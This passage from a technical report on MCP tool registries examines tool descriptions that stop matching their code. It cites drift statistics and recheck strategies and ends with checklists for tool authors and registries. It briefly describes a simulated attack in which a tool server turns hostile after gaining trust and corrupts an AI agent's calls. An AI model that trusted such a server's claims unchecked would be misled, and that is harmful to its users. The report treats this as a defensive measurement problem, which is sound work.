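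Systems that monitor only the text miss descriptions that were not updated when the code changed. Glama, for example, skips any tool whose hash is unchanged, so a tool can keep its A grade after an update makes its description false. For servers that users install, a registry can compare the text with the code each time a new package version is released.

Outsiders can't see a remote server's code, but they can repeat test calls and compare the responses. *ProbeID* (2026) did this on 16 servers. From 22 days onward, seven tools gave different responses, although every server still reported the same version number. One of the seven reports current conditions, so a different response isn't always a fault. In a simulated attack where a server turned hostile after gaining trust, checking responses reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Test calls work best for tools that only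 read data, because repeating a payment or a deletion would need a demo account.

Bharti tested whether a registry could save effort by concentrating its rechecks on servers that had changed before. Rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the existing servers that went on to change their descriptions. Few servers had any past changes, and about half of all description changes were on newly arrived servers. New servers were also more likely to change. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate of description changes fell by about 80% between the first week and the tenth.

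Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which happened about 39 times a day, and rechecking the whole catalog at regular intervals. Checking all of the roughly 19,000 servers weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day, and checking them monthly would take about 630. Checking tool entries would take more work, because servers in Afsar's sample had 14 tools on average. But comparing hashes takes little computing power, and only the changed entries would need a full review.

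A registry should also record which text each verdict refers to. Bharti's scanner had 747 verdicts, 4% of its total, on descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

### Checklists for authors and registries

For a tool author, in order:

1. **State every side effect, including those in services the tool calls.** An undeclared side effect was the main fault in 2.8% of the described tools in the Fudan study.
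2. **Delete any claim that the code doesn't support.** Overclaimed functionality was the most common mismatch in that study, at 35.4% of cases.
3. **Explain when to use the tool, and name the alternative if there is one.** Usage guidance was inadequate for 44.5% of tools in Glama's directory.
4. **Explain each parameter in the input schema, including what happens if the model leaves it out.** Removing these explanations lowered average task completion on ToolBench by about four percentage points.
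5. **Set all four annotations explicitly.** In the remote census, 47.2% of tools outside the largest publisher had none.
6. **Choose a name that identifies the service or the object.** Microsoft found 32 tools called `search`.
7. **Compare the entry with the code before every release.** Almost a third of the initial tools in *MCPEvol-Bench* were later modified.

For a registry or directory, in order:

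1. **Store the tool entries for every version, with a hash of each.** None of the official registry's 72,606 records contained a tool definition.
2. **Refuse entries that lack a description or annotations.** The Fudan researchers found no description for 11.3% of Python tools, and Afsar found no annotations on 58.8% of tools on local servers.
3. **Compare descriptions with code, or with test calls if the code is private.** The Fudan study flagged 11.2% of described tools as inconsistent.
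4. **Check again when the entry, the package version or the remote address changes.** Kraishan's 370 relocated servers kept their registry names.
5. **Go through the whole catalog on a fixed schedule, and check new servers more often.** Ranking servers by past changes missed about 80% of the existing servers that later changed their descriptions.
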